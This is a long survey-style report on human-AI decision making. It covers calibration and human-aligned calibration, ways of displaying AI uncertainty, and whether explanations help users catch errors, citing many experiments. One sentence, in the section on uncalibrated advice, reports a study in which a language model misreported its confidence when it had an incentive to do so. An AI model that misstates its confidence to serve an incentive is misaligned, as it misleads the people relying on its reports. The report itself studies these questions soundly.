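The formula treats the person as equally reliable on every case, but professionals are surer of some cases than others, and they combine this confidence with the AI's. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that this can lead to poor decisions even if the AI's scores are perfectly calibrated.

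Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat 400 patients for an infection. The AI's score rises with a blood marker, and the doctor's suspicion rises with fever. Infection can cause either sign, but a common drug reaction causes both, and neither the doctor nor the AI knows which patients took the drug. The numbers of infected patients are as follows:

| | AI score 40% | AI score 60% |
|---|---|---|
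| Doctor thinks infection unlikely | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Doctor thinks infection likely | 70 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients with a score of 40% have an infection, as do 120 of the 200 with a score of 60%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, because infection is more common among the patients the doctor suspects (55% compared with 45%). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to treat patients when exactly one of the two signs points to infection, which gives 300 right decisions. But no sensible doctor would treat a patient when one sign points to infection and refuse treatment when both do. Without that reversal, the best policy is to treat everyone except the patients for whom neither sign points to infection, which gives 280 right decisions.

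Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure this problem with the maximum alignment error:

MAE = max [P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *a*, *H* = *h*) − P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = *a*′, *H* = *h*′)], for *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′

*Y* = 1 means the event, here an infection, occurs. *A* is the AI's confidence in the event, and *H* is the person's confidence before seeing *A*. The error is the largest drop in the event's true frequency when at least one confidence rises and neither falls. In the example, it is 80% − 40% = 40 percentage points. If there is no such drop, the scores are perfectly aligned with the person, and a policy without reversals can be optimal. The theorem shows that harmful misalignment can occur with calibrated scores, but not how often this happens in practice.

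The proposed remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's scores separately for each level of the person's confidence. When the doctor suspects an infection, the AI would display 70% instead of 40%, and 40% instead of 60%. When the doctor doesn't suspect one, it would display 10% instead of 40%, and 80% instead of 60%. A doctor who treats above 50% would then make all 300 right decisions. Multicalibration requires the software to record the doctor's judgement before it displays a score.

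### The card game

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea in an online card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile and gave their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could change their guess.

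Three groups of about 100 people used the same calibrated AI. The researchers varied its alignment with the participants by controlling which cards participants saw. In one group, the visible cards were skewed in the same direction as the AI's error, so participants saw too many red cards when the AI's confidence in red was too high for that pile. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.06 and 0.10 in the other two.

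The researchers counted a guess as optimal if it matched the more common colour in the pile. Among participants whose first guess was not optimal, those in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the optimal guess. However, these groups also saw different cards, so alignment may not explain the whole gap.

A fourth group provides a cleaner comparison. It saw cards chosen in the same way as the poorly aligned group, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's scores by multicalibration, using data from 302 other participants. This reduced the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, but the rate of optimal final guesses rose by only about two percentage points. The evidence for a gain was strong when the first guess was already optimal and weak when it was not. The adjustment was fairly coarse, and the researchers expect a finer one to help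 more.

Alignment may matter more for how quickly people learn to use a system. With four levels of human confidence and 13 possible AI scores, a user of a misaligned AI may have to learn the best decision for each of 52 combinations. If the AI is aligned, the user only has to learn four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) proves a general version of this. Over *T* decisions, the expected loss from learning grows at least as fast as √(|*H*| × |*B*| × *T*) in the worst case, where |*H*| and |*B*| are the numbers of human and AI confidence levels. With perfect alignment, it grows no faster than √(|*H*| × *T* × log *T*), however many different scores the AI can give. On replayed data from the card game and four other tasks, algorithms that assumed alignment learned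 faster on all but the task about people's incomes. This does not show that doctors would learn faster, because the learners were computer programs.

### Real users and missing feedback

Users have to learn how reliable an AI is at each confidence score, and they can do so quickly under favourable conditions. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 online participants to predict from the confidence score alone whether an AI's answer was right. At the start, participants treated a score of 50% as if it meant about 65%. Over 50 trials, their accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with the standard scores, from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. In another group, high scores meant that the AI was probably wrong. That group's accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of its participants never learned the pattern.

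These participants got feedback within seconds, and the scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have reached 97%. Professionals often learn the outcome years later or not at all, so few of them work under such conditions.

Without feedback, most people do not notice when confidence scores are too high or too low. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 participants identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Only 26% of participants recognised that the overconfident AI was overconfident, and 29% recognised that the underconfident one was underconfident. The AI raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 points when its average confidence matched its own accuracy, by 7.2 points when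 it was overconfident and by 6.5 points when it was underconfident. In a second experiment, another 126 participants were told about the miscalibration and received feedback on practice tasks. About three quarters then recognised it, but they also trusted the AI's answers less and rejected more of the correct ones. Their final results did not improve significantly. Warning users that a tool's scores run high is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the scores.

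Users also need to know their own accuracy. If the person who is right 70% of the time believes they are right 90% of the time, they will follow the 75% accurate AI from the earlier example too rarely, and the combined accuracy falls from 85.3% to 82.8%. The AI's scores can distort this self-assessment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own answers moves towards the AI's, so people who are already overconfident but less confident than the AI become more overconfident.

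As with abstention, the benefit shrinks when the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for people. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 online workers predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Seeing the AI's confidence led participants to follow it more often on high-confidence cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. They had already mostly agreed with the AI on those cases, and they were no more accurate than the AI on low-confidence cases, so keeping their own answers there did not help.

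In the 1,000-case example, the person kept their own answer in 306 cases and was right in 70% of them. If these cases are hard for people too and the person gets only half of them right, combined accuracy falls from 85.3% to 79.2%.

Another error is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each 80% sure that a scan shows a tumour, and half of such scans show one. If their evidence is independent, the two judgements together justify about 94% confidence. If both judgements rest on the same shadow, the justified confidence may still be 80%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that AI advice can make decisions worse when people treat overlapping evidence as independent.

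Professional radiologists seem to make this mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap with their own information. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reports that they had been told the scores were well calibrated, but many still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. This experiment deserves more weight than the dot experiment in a hospital's decision, because its participants were professionals working on medical cases.

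### The case for uncalibrated advice

If users misread calibrated scores, a developer could distort the scores to compensate. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks, such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. The advice was presented as an AI's but was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, but people changed their response only about half the time after seeing it. The researchers modelled this behaviour and used the model to choose a new scale that made the advice look more confident. In a follow-up with British participants on two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher with the inflated scores than with the original ones.

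The advice in these tasks was usually better than the participants' own judgement, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' random hedges helped by making people follow a weak AI less. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or give participants feedback on individual questions. They acknowledge that inflated scores can mislead users and say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use.

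*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested confidence scores adjusted to offset the way people misjudge probabilities, as described by prospect theory. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, the system displays 90% when the true figure is 80%. In experiments on rain forecasts and loan approvals, lay participants' decisions followed the adjusted scores more closely than ordinary calibrated ones, although participants did not report more trust. Following the scores more closely is desirable only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it.

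For training, the best distortion may be in the opposite direction, towards underconfidence. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices learned to recognise cancerous white blood cells with an AI that was 94% accurate. They saw its answers with underconfident scores, calibrated scores or no scores. When they later worked without the AI, only those who had seen the underconfident scores were better calibrated than before. Accuracy rose by about three points in every group.

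A distortion that suits a hesitant beginner may therefore harm an expert who already follows the AI too readily, and it may stop working once users learn from experience what the scores really mean. A provider that profits from heavy use also has a reason to prefer inflated scores. Language models can distort their confidence without any such decision by the provider. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a current model misreported its confidence at nearly every level of belief when it had an incentive to do so. For now, calibrated scores are the safer default, since a deployer can at least check them against outcomes.

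### What to test before buying

A hospital choosing between two products needs more than the providers' accuracy figures. It could run each product on past local cases with known outcomes and have its own staff judge the same cases without AI, recording their answers and their confidence. This gives *θ*, the AUC and *c*, which the formula uses to roughly estimate the accuracy users could achieve if they read the scores well. If that estimate is barely higher than the accuracy of the AI or the staff alone, the score probably isn't worth the time staff spend on it.

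The staff's accuracy on the AI's low-confidence cases is worth measuring separately, because they would keep their own answers in those cases. The hospital can use the same data to check for misalignment by sorting the cases by staff confidence and AI score, as in the infection example, and seeing whether the event becomes more frequent as either one rises. Corvelo Benz and colleagues recommend collecting such data to compare products and adjust their scores.

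These checks need many cases. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a test on 300 cases contains only about 30 errors, so an AUC of 0.80 is uncertain by about ±0.08. With four levels of staff confidence and five bands of AI scores, even 1,000 cases average only 50 per combination.

A product that passes still needs a trial with the people who will use it, working at their normal pace and without instant feedback. One group should see the AI's answers with scores and another the answers alone, so that the hospital can tell what the scores add. The main result should be the number of right decisions, counted separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, measuring only whether people followed the AI more when it was more confident would have made the scores look like a success. A software update can also move the switch point that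 staff have learned, which is another reason to repeat the checks after every update.

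## How uncertainty is shown on the screen

A developer can display the same estimate in many ways, and professionals act on what they see. The skin-lesion model described earlier gave one photograph about 84% for a mole, 11% for melanoma and 4% for a keratosis. The table lists what a doctor might see, and some of its figures are invented.

| Format | On the screen | A likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
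| Overall accuracy | The system is right in 80% of cases | This answer has an 80% chance of being right |
| Percentage for the case | Mole, 84% | The other 16% is the risk of melanoma |
| Natural frequency | Of 100 answers like this one, 84 are right | The system has seen 100 lesions like this one |
| Words | Probably a mole | "Probably" means what this reader would mean by it |
| Interval | Chance of a mole: 70% to 93% | Both ends are as likely as the middle |
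| Shading | "Mole" in a pale colour | The lesion is a mild case |
| Prediction set | Mole or melanoma | The two are equally likely |
| Record on similar cases | Right on 45 of 50 similar lesions | The 50 lesions resemble this one in every way that matters |

Researchers have tested several of these formats, though mostly on lay people.

### Overall accuracy and the record on similar cases

Overall accuracy is the easiest figure to display, because the provider already has it, but it is the same for every case. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on doctors' reliance on AI, recommends showing the system's record on similar past cases instead. It cites a controlled study with 272 participants that tested five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing the record on similar cases did.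 The paper adds that the record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to have reported the same study a year earlier, since the research team, the number of participants and the five groups match. The participants were American adults recruited online, not doctors. They guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000, using facts such as age, education and working hours. After ten practice rounds, each participant made 40 guesses for a bonus and learned after each one whether it was right. One group had no AI, and the other four saw the answers of an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

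The last two columns of the table give the odds that participants followed a wrong answer, relative to the group that saw only the AI's answer. "Confident" means that the confidence figure for the case was above 80%, whether or not the group saw it.

| What participants saw | Right decisions | AI wrong but confident | AI wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
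| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| Answer and record on similar cases | 81.5% | 1.88 | 0.55 |

Only the groups shown a confidence score or a record did significantly better than the group without AI. Both figures led people to follow the AI more when the figure was high and less when it was low. This helped when the AI's error came with a low figure and did harm when it came with a high one.

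These results do not support the claim about confident errors. When the AI was wrong but confident, participants who saw the record followed the AI more often than those who saw only its answer. They followed it less often than participants who saw a confidence score, but that difference was not significant. The record also could not have exposed errors that the confidence score missed, because the researchers had picked cases in which both figures fell on the same side of 80%.

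The gains were also small. The group shown the record on similar cases beat the group shown only the AI's answer by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance, and the AI alone would have scored 80%. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a figure for the individual case helps more than overall accuracy, but it does not show that the record on similar cases is better than a confidence score.

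Participants who saw the extra figures did not report understanding the AI any better. Gurney and colleagues conclude that people learn to rely on a system appropriately from exposure rather than explanation. This may be true when users get immediate feedback, as these participants did.

A hospital can check the AI's record on similar cases by counting, but it is hard to decide which cases are similar. Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of simple questions, to predict where the AI would go wrong. They treated cases in the same branch as similar. The tree predicted whether the AI was right with only 66% accuracy. Narrower groups resemble the current case more closely but contain fewer cases, which makes the AI's success rate less certain. If the AI was right on 9 of 10 similar cases, its true success rate could plausibly lie between 60% and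 98%. With 90 of 100, the range shrinks to between 83% and 94%. Showing "90%" for both hides this difference, so the screen should also show the number of cases.

A simpler approach is to give the AI's accuracy for each type of case. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), people checked statements against non-disclosure agreements with an AI's help. Their instructions gave its accuracy as 93% for statements that align with the agreement, 90% for statements that the agreement does not discuss and 75% for statements that contradict it. The model's confidence scores had no clear relation to its accuracy even after calibration, so these figures could well be a better guide than the scores.

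Accuracy figures are easy to misread because a reviewer checking statements against an agreement does not know in advance which ones contradict it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements do, and the AI recognises 75 of them but also wrongly marks 75 others as contradictions. Its accuracy on contradictions is 75%, but its "contradicts" answers are right only 50% of the time. A reviewer looking at one of those answers needs the 50% figure.

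Developers can also describe in words where an AI tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that such descriptions improved overall accuracy on some tasks but not on one with satellite images. On one of the tasks that improved, the gain came mainly from cases the descriptions did not cover, where people relied on the AI more than before. A list of known weaknesses may therefore lead users to trust the AI more on everything not listed, which helps only if the list is fairly complete.

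### Percentages and natural frequencies

A confidence percentage for each case is compact, and software can sort cases by it, but a high percentage does not always persuade people. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 373 members of the public judged whether written accounts of operations, car accidents and missed deadlines were true. They saw the verdict and confidence of a fictional lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Participants followed the more accurate detector more closely. But the more confident the detector was, the more they departed from its verdict, especially when it classed an account as a lie. Their final judgements were no better than the detector's own, and sometimes worse.

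Part of this may be arithmetic, since an extreme prediction leaves more room to move towards the middle. But that would not explain why the effect was stronger for accusations. Loconte and colleagues suggest that the social consequences of calling someone a liar and people's overconfidence in their ability to detect lies may play a role. Officials who receive fraud warnings might react the same way, though the participants in this experiment had no professional experience to draw on and made no real accusations.

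A natural frequency restates a percentage as a count, such as "84 of 100 answers like this one are right", so readers don't have to work out what "84%" refers to. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, compared formats in a skin-cancer screening task. Calibrated percentages alone were not enough to improve reliance, but when participants saw the calibrated figures as frequencies, they adjusted their reliance more appropriately and were less prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's first opinion. Age and familiarity with statistics also made a difference. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, cite the same study but consider the evidence for frequencies inconclusive.

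No format can protect users from an error that the model makes with high confidence. In Cao, Liu and Huang's experiment, 86% of participants recognised one cancer on their own, but only 46% did so with an AI that was wrong and 94% confident. High confidence helped on other images. Only 6% correctly judged one harmless lesion on their own, compared with 56% when the AI was right and 100% confident. Across 15 such cases, average accuracy rose from 53% to 67% with the AI, which was right on 12 of them (80%). The participants were right only about half the time without help, so they don't represent dermatologists well, who would have more reason to override a confident AI.

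### Words, traffic lights and prediction sets

Words are quick to read but vague. As mentioned earlier, chatbot users relied on answers at clearly different rates when the chatbot said "pretty sure" and when it said "fairly sure". A developer can tie each word to a range of percentages, but this turns the display into a set of categories, and the cut-offs between them start to matter. The same is true of traffic lights, which also sort uncertainty into categories.

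Markus and colleagues tested traffic lights against decimal numbers with 104 participants, about half of them students and the rest employed. Participants played customer-service staff for a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters and chose one of eight prepared replies to each email. An AI ranked the replies, placing the right one first for eight of the ten emails and second for the other two.

| | Decimals shown for first and second reply | Lights shown | Right with decimals | Right with lights |
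|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| Email B | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

For email B, the lights put both replies in the same category, so participants had to compare them, while the decimals made the wrong reply look better. For email A, the right reply fell below a cut-off and got a red light, which apparently led some participants to rule it out. The decimals also led to more right answers on a third email, a result the researchers cannot explain. Perceived workload did not differ significantly between the groups. With only one email of each kind, the experiment cannot show which format is better in general, but it shows that the same cut-offs can help with one email and mislead on another.

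Two yellow lights work much like a prediction set with two answers, the kind of list that conformal prediction produces. A longer set indicates more doubt, whereas a list that always contains the three most likely answers is equally long for easy and hard cases. A set also shows which alternatives remain, and a doctor can use these to choose the next test.

Whether a set improves decisions depends on how well the user chooses from it. If the set contains the right answer with probability *k*, and the user picks the right answer from such sets with probability *w*, a user who never looks outside the set is right with probability

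*k* × *w*

Suppose a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time, and the system's sets of possible diagnoses contain the right one in 90% of cases. The sets help only if the doctor picks the right diagnosis in more than about 78% (0.70 ÷ 0.90) of the cases where the set contains it. This is easy if most sets have one or two answers, but a set that lists every diagnosis doesn't help. The doctor also can't exceed 90% without overruling the system, because the right answer is missing from the set in 10% of cases. Users therefore need to know that an answer outside the set is unlikely to be right but still could be. In Email A, for example, a red light on the right reply had a similar effect to leaving it out of the set.

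Showing a percentage next to each answer would keep users from treating the answers as equally likely. But it could also bring back the problem with email B, where a small lead made people stop comparing.

### Intervals and shading

An interval can describe a quantity or a probability. If a system forecasts how many nurses a ward will need, a 95% prediction interval should contain the actual number 95% of the time. An interval around a probability shows how precisely the model has estimated the risk. If a model puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 20%, an interval from 18% to 22% indicates a well-established moderate risk, while an interval from 5% to 50% means that the estimate is very uncertain for such patients.

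In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had twelve ward managers or assistant ward managers and four nurses at a hospital use a prototype that forecast care demand and staff absences for the next 30 days. A dark line showed the most likely value. In one version, a lighter band around it showed the 95% interval, and a note behind an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

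Participants had to name the days in an eleven-day period that fitted a description. The researchers scored their answers from 0 to 1, taking off marks for days they missed and days they wrongly named. Participants scored at least 0.94 when asked which days required action. With the band on the screen, they scored 0.38 when asked on which days the forecast of care demand was least uncertain, and 0.31 when asked on which days the forecast of absences was most uncertain. Many looked for where the band was highest or lowest instead of where it was widest or narrowest. A ward manager who reads the band this way mistakes a busy day for an uncertain one.

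Participants' confidence in their decisions fell from 5.00 out of 7 without the band to 3.94 with it. Lower confidence can be appropriate on days when the forecast is uncertain, but these participants mostly could not identify those days. A third version also showed how earlier forecasts had compared with actual demand. Confidence with this version was 4.44, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. Participants always used this version last, so practice may also have affected the result.

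Some participants understood the band but did not know how to act on it. One asked, "What do I do with the uncertainty?" Another sensibly suggested planning extra staff for days when absences were hard to predict. A third wondered why the system could predict absences well on some days and not on others. This is in effect a question about aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which users cannot answer from the band alone. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest replacing static bands with alternatives such as coloured risk categories or a written warning on very uncertain days. These are easier to read, although the customer-service experiment shows that coloured categories can also mislead.

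The study had only 16 participants, all from one hospital, and the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions. It is still more relevant to hospitals than most experiments on how to display uncertainty, because the participants were professionals doing something close to their own work. A deployer could easily copy the method before installing a system by showing staff two cases and asking which one the AI is less sure about.

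The University of California, San Francisco, has registered a trial, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, to test whether clinicians do better when an AI's diagnostic output includes a 95% interval. It plans to have about 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assess eight written cases of chest pain or breathlessness. They will first estimate the probability of five diagnoses, then see the AI's output, with or without the interval, and revise their estimates. Half of the AI's predictions will be deliberately misleading. The trial was not yet recruiting in May 2026.

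The trial also tests a format that combines the AI's evidence with the clinician's own estimate. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a blood clot in the lung at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the AI's result is six times as likely in patients with a clot as in patients without one, the odds become 6 to 4, and the screen shows 60%. This format spares the doctor a calculation that most people do badly, but the 60% is correct only if the AI's evidence is independent of whatever led the doctor to say 20%.

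Shading shows uncertainty in the answer itself. *Shades of Uncertainty* (Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts of Alzheimer's disease at several points over two years. The forecasts used green for normal cognition, blue for mild impairment and red for Alzheimer's. In one version, a strip at the edge turned black if the forecast was uncertain. The other version also made the colours darker and duller as uncertainty increased.

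The 37 participants in the first experiment, mostly graduate students, were more confident in their decisions with the simple strip (8.7 out of 10) than with shading (6.8). They also trusted the forecasts more with the strip when deciding, but afterwards rated the shaded version as more reliable. Some found the shaded images blurred or vague. In a second experiment, ten experts in neuroimaging and dementia were also more confident with the strip but trusted the shaded version more. The experts' average ratings for the two versions add up to exactly 10 on each of four aspects of trust, so they may have expressed a single preference between the versions instead of rating each separately.

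The experts changed their judgement in about a third of cases when they saw the same patient in the other format. The format may matter, but experts also sometimes change their judgement when they see the same image twice, and the experiment did not measure how often. Reyes and colleagues compared trust and confidence, not accuracy, so neither experiment shows which version leads to better judgements. One expert said that "uncertainty is not a proof of validity" and wanted to see tests on outside data first.

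### Separate results for each data source

Many systems combine several kinds of data, such as a scan, blood results and a patient's history. A developer could show what each source suggested separately, to warn users when the sources disagree. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this in November 2026 with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars but did not deal in them professionally. Each participant judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high.

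In one study, an AI gave participants overall advice about cars that was right for 75% of them. Half of the participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the technical details. Half of those who saw these separate conclusions, and half of those who didn't, got written explanations. In the study, "appropriate reliance" means the share of final decisions that were right.

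| What participants saw | Right decisions | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 61.8% | 67.8% | 43.8% |
| Separate results and explanations | 66.9% | 77.4% | 35.4% |

The other two groups fell in between, with 63.1% for separate results alone and 63.9% for explanations alone. The improvement from 61.8% to 66.9% is statistically significant. It came from participants following the AI more often, which helps when the AI is right three times out of four. In every 100 decisions, participants with the fullest screen accepted about seven more pieces of right advice but caught two fewer errors.

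In the same table, participants with the fuller screen did 9.6 points better when the AI's advice was right and 8.4 points worse when it was wrong. If their behaviour stayed the same, the fuller screen would improve results for any AI that was right in more than about 47% of cases and worsen them for any AI below that. A buyer who looks only at the share of right decisions could therefore mistake a more persuasive display for one that reveals errors. Participants with the fullest screen still did worse than the AI would have done alone.

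When the results for the photographs and the technical details agreed, showing them separately raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the two results disagreed, showing them separately made almost no difference.

In this study, agreement between the AI's separate results was no reason to trust it more, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the results agreed. Both results also came from the same language model, which could make the same mistake twice. In a real system, disagreement may well predict errors, and users who get feedback might learn to treat it as a warning. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate results only when they conflict, along with what the conflict means for reliability. That would remove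 the false reassurance of agreement, but developers would first have to show that conflicts predict errors in their system.

### Doubts that a percentage cannot express

Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, argue that much professional doubt does not fit any of these numerical formats. They accept that a 70% chance of a bacterial infection can be meaningful, but their main example is a patient who visits a doctor often with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse. The doctor has to decide whether to ask directly, what to write in the record and how either choice could affect the patient's safety. More data would not settle these questions, because reasonable people can interpret the same situation differently and professional norms change. Delacroix and colleagues call this hermeneutic uncertainty. They fear that systems that display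 only measurable doubts will draw professionals' attention away from other doubts and weaken the skills needed to notice them.

Simple decision theory supports part of this argument. Suppose acting on a suspicion brings a benefit *B* if the suspicion is right and does harm *H* if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile when the probability *p* that the suspicion is right satisfies

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *B*)

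If the benefit is four times the harm, the doctor should act when the probability is above 20%. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. An AI might estimate the probability *p*, but the harm *H* and the benefit *B* depend on what matters to the patient and what the profession considers acceptable. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage is therefore not enough to settle the decision. Delacroix and colleagues go further and doubt that a probability is always the right way to frame such a judgement. The percentage is still useful, because a doctor needs to know how likely an infection or an injury is.

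One proposal is for professions to decide collectively how AI systems express uncertainty. In medicine, groups of doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would agree when a system should raise a possible concern about abuse and how to word it, then revise both with experience. The system might suggest giving the patient more time to talk instead of displaying a risk score. For teachers, an on-screen marker could distinguish comments on grammar from comments that depend on a contested cultural interpretation.

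Delacroix and colleagues support the proposal with examples rather than experiments. The nurse-scheduling study partly tests it. The developers worked with practitioners, including an experienced shift planner, but the ward managers still misread the uncertainty bands. This is only weak evidence against the proposal, because the proposal calls for continuing revision by a whole profession. It suggests that approval from the few practitioners who help with a design is not enough, and that their colleagues who had no part in it should test the result.

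Wording agreed by a committee would also be harder to check than a percentage. A hospital can compare an 80% score with outcomes, but it cannot do that with a suggestion to consider the patient's family situation. If the suggestion appeared for nearly every patient, it would carry almost no information.

Researchers could still test the idea if the cases have no single right answer. They could give doctors the same written cases with a risk score, the agreed wording or both. Reviewers who did not know which version each doctor had seen could then judge whether the doctor noticed the open question, asked for relevant information and gave sound reasons. In some cases the suggestion should be misplaced, to test whether doctors recognise this.

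## Whether explanations reveal errors

A percentage or a shaded band can show a doctor that an output is doubtful, but not why. Many systems also display an explanation, on the theory that someone who sees why a model classified a lesion as melanoma will notice when the reason is bad. This works only if users can tell explanations of wrong outputs from explanations of right ones.

Suppose an AI is wrong about 20% of skin lesions and marks the part of each photograph that most influenced its answer. The marked area misses the lesion in 30% of the wrong cases and in 10% of the right ones. The doctor can then update the odds of an error:

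odds after seeing the explanation = odds before × P(explanation | output wrong) ÷ P(explanation | output right)

Before the user sees the marked area, the odds that the model is wrong are 1 to 4, a 20% chance. If the marked area misses the lesion, the odds triple to 3 to 4, a 43% chance. If it is on the lesion, the chance of an error falls only to 16%. If the marks missed the lesion equally often when the model was right and when it was wrong, they would not change the odds, however accurately they reflected the model's workings.

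### Feature attributions and heat maps

A feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. One common method uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. Suppose a sepsis model gives a risk of 10% to a patient with normal temperature and blood pressure, 30% with only a fever, 20% with only low blood pressure, and 60% with both. A fever raises the risk by 20 points if blood pressure is normal and by 40 points if it is low, so the fever's Shapley value is the average, 30 points. The value for low blood pressure is the average of 10 and 30, or 20 points. The two values add up to the full 50-point rise from 10% to 60%.

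These attributions explain the prediction correctly, but they would be the same for a patient with sepsis and for one with identical inputs who has flu and takes a drug that lowers blood pressure. A doctor who knows about the drug can still catch the error, and the attributions help by drawing attention to the blood pressure.

For images, developers display attributions as heat maps. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) made theirs by occlusion. Their software covered a square of 20 by 20 pixels, recorded how much the model's score for its answer changed, then moved the square by 10 pixels and repeated this. The strongest colour marked the areas where covering the image changed the score most. Grad-CAM, a common method in dermatology, uses the network's internal activity instead. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer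 Detection Using Computer Vision* warns that heat maps are often noisy, can change substantially after small changes to the image, and may highlight broad regions instead of precise structures.

Heat maps sometimes look different when the model is wrong. *Cluster Paths* (2025) compares maps for four photographs of faces. The maps mostly highlighted hair in the two that the network classified correctly, but highlighted eyes, noses and mouths in the two it got wrong. Four photographs are too few to show how often this happens, and a map can also highlight the right area when the model misclassifies what is there. If the model mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma, the map may well highlight the mole.

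Developers also use heat maps to look for faults that affect many cases. *Feature salience* (2026) cites a classifier for photographs of horses and cars, where a heat map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared in only one of the two categories. Many people took this as proof that heat maps can reveal what a model has learned. The paper argues that attributions depend on how conspicuous a feature is, rather than how informative it is for the task. A highlighted watermark is therefore a good reason to test whether removing it changes the model's answers, but the map alone does not show that the model relies on it.

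### Similar cases and counterfactuals

A system can also support its answer with similar-looking earlier cases. How much these reveal depends on how the system selects them. In the dermatology experiments described below, the system showed only images with the same label as its prediction. A harmless mole that the model had mistaken for melanoma therefore appeared next to pictures of melanomas, just as a real melanoma would. Users could detect the error only by noticing that the pictures did not match the mole very well. Showing the closest confirmed cases, whatever their diagnosis, would be more informative. If seven of the ten closest were harmless moles, a doctor would have reason to doubt an answer of melanoma.

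A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, an official might learn that a benefit claim would not have been flagged for fraud if the claimant had lived at the same address for 13 months instead of 11. Depending on such a minor detail does not show that the flag is wrong, because a small change can also reverse a correct flag when the case is close to the threshold. A confidence score often already shows that a case is close to the threshold.

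*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment with 118 non-experts in which counterfactual images scored higher than two attribution methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. None of these outcomes measures whether people caught more errors.

Some counterfactual methods are designed to explain errors. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) describes one that alters a misclassified image until the model classifies it correctly, then compares the network's activity before and after to find the regions responsible for the mistake. Because someone must already know the correct answer, the method can help a developer study past errors but can't warn a doctor about an error in a current patient's case.

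### Reported and composed explanations

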